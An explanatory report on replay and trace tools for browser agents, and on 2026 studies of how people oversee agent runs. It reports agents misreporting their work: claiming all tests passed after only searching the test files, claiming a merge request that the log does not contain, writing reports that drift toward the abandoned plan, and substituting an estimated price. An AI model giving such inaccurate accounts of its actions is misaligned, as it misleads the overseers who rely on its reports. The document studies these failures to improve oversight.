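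Laminar traces the agent's software as well as its browser. A trace is made up of spans, each timing one piece of work, such as a model call, a tool call or a browser action. Laminar's *Session replay for browser agents* describes a replay synchronized with the trace, so a viewer who stops at a puzzling click can find the model call that led to it. The trace can also explain a pause, for example by showing that a 14-second gap was a 12-second model call followed by two seconds of loading.

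The table compares the five services. "Not documented" doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

| Service | What it records | Idle time | What it marks or lists | Reasoning or tool calls beside the picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browserbase | Pixels, when the screen changes | Stores no new frames while the screen is still; skipping not documented | Page loads, browser events and network requests | Operations in a separate Stagehand tab; reasoning not documented |
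| Kernel | Pixels, at up to 20 frames a second | Developer can stop recording; skipping not documented | Not documented | No, logs are a separate tool |
| Cloudflare | DOM changes and input events | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| AWS | DOM changes, actions, console and network | Not documented | Pages and actions; timeline markers in a sample viewer | Not documented |
| Laminar | The browser run, by a method it doesn't specify, and the agent's trace | Not documented | Model calls, tool calls and browser steps | Model and tool calls, synchronised with the replay |

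Browserless, another browser host, offers both DOM recording, through its rrweb-based *Session Replay*, and video recording, through a separate feature.

### Markers from the agent's own log

An agent's log can contain the user's request, the agent's stated plan, and each tool call with its result. A program can use this information to mark mistakes that a website accepts. If the user asked for a hotel room in July and the agent selected June, the program could mark the click. It would have to compare the click with the user's request rather than the agent's plan, because an agent that misread "July" as "June" would also write June in its plan.

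A log also makes it easier to find repeated attempts. In the study reported in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which presents a tool for examining coding agents' logs, participants looked for loops in which an agent ran the same command with the same parameters at least three times. Because this definition has no time limit, a similar rule for browsers would catch an agent that clicked "Submit" five times at eight-second intervals, which none of the published rage-click rules would. It would also mark an agent that correctly clicked a calendar's "Next" button repeatedly, unless the rule checked whether the page had changed.

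Some of an agent's problems don't show on the web page. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram with errors in red and lets the user restart from a chosen point. In one case, a user found three errors in one branch of a run, including a shell command that failed because its argument list was too long. The remedy was to give the agent permission to write files, so that its tasks could save their output directly. If a browser agent had a similar problem during a booking, a recording of the website would show only a pause.

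Markers could also show when an agent asked for approval or help. At launch, Cloudflare let a person take over a live browser session, and planned to let the agent signal when it needed this. If the log includes the request and the reply, a support worker can see when control passed to the person and back. With a website's recorder, the worker can only guess this from mouse movements.

### Thin and misleading logs

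An agent's log contains both an automatic record of its actions and text the agent wrote about them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. This is partly unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a model asked to work out from the report alone what types of action the agent had taken also averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

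The study also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan. The researchers reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to lists of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then found the longest series of actions that appeared in the same order in two lists, allowing gaps, which they called LCS. Their "repair index" is

`LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|`

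where `|R|` is the number of actions in the report. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions appear in the plan, in order, but only the edit appears in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

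Across the 2,327 sessions with all three lists, the median was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). Reviewers most need a marker when the agent has departed from its plan, but that is also when a marker based on the agent's report is least reliable.

Some agents reported results that none of their actions could have produced. One reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claimed results that no logged action checked. For a web agent, that might mean marking "I placed the order" when the agent never opened a confirmation page.

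A marker for the model's reasoning would often have little text to display. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any recorded thinking, with a median length of 40 characters, or about seven words. All the sessions involved coding agents, and 83% used Claude Code, so web agents may differ. The researchers considered comparing these sessions with two data sets from outside coding, but one contained only actions and no text from the agent, and they didn't process the other in time.

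The agent's text can also be wrong about the result of an action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The text log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A marker based on the log would have repeated the mistake, but the picture beside it would have shown the two items actually in the basket.

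### What helps people find errors?

Watching a finished run is only one way to supervise an agent. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and monitored it as it worked. Most of the experiments below study people who return after the agent has finished, as a replay viewer does.

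Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, which shows an agent's steps in text alongside screenshots and a live browser. They gave it three tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed.

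The second study compared three ways to summarize finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a "citation" summary linked statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
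| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary had its own tasks, which may explain some of the differences. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A timeline that shows only a series of sensible actions could falsely reassure viewers in the same way.

In the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the full log, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with this display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from accepting more right answers.

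The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the ordinary log. This may be partly because the display showed a green tick even when the agent had incorrectly recorded that it had met a requirement. The researchers had deliberately followed the agent's account, so the study gives some idea of what can happen when markers repeat an agent's mistakes.

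In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried showing people only the pages that supported the agent's answer. They first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only 25% of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The HANSEL system uses a language model to select the important pages, then opens them in a working browser with the agent's searches and filters restored and the evidence highlighted in red.

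Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for some and a display with the agent's steps and source links for the others. Among those who reached the correct answer, HANSEL reduced the average time from 168 seconds to 130. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL, far more than accuracy.

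HANSEL's selection suits someone who wants to check an answer. It deliberately leaves out failed attempts and blocked pages, which a developer would need to find out why the agent took so long. In one run, an agent was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest a museum and answered from general knowledge, without using a web page as evidence. HANSEL would have no page to show, and its absence would be a warning to the user.

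Accuracy improved most clearly on an easier task, finding facts in a log. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about research runs, such as how an agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. The AgentGUI tool separates reasoning from tool calls and draws a timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity. Participants took 90 seconds per question with it and 145 with a standard log viewer, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from one participant who scored only 50% with the standard viewer.

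The most relevant result for idle time may come from AgentGUI, whose timeline labels long stretches of a run instead of hiding them. Participants using AgentGUI were 59 seconds faster at answering questions about how the agent had spent its time. But the study used logs rather than browser recordings, and none of these experiments compared a replay that skips idle time with one that doesn't.
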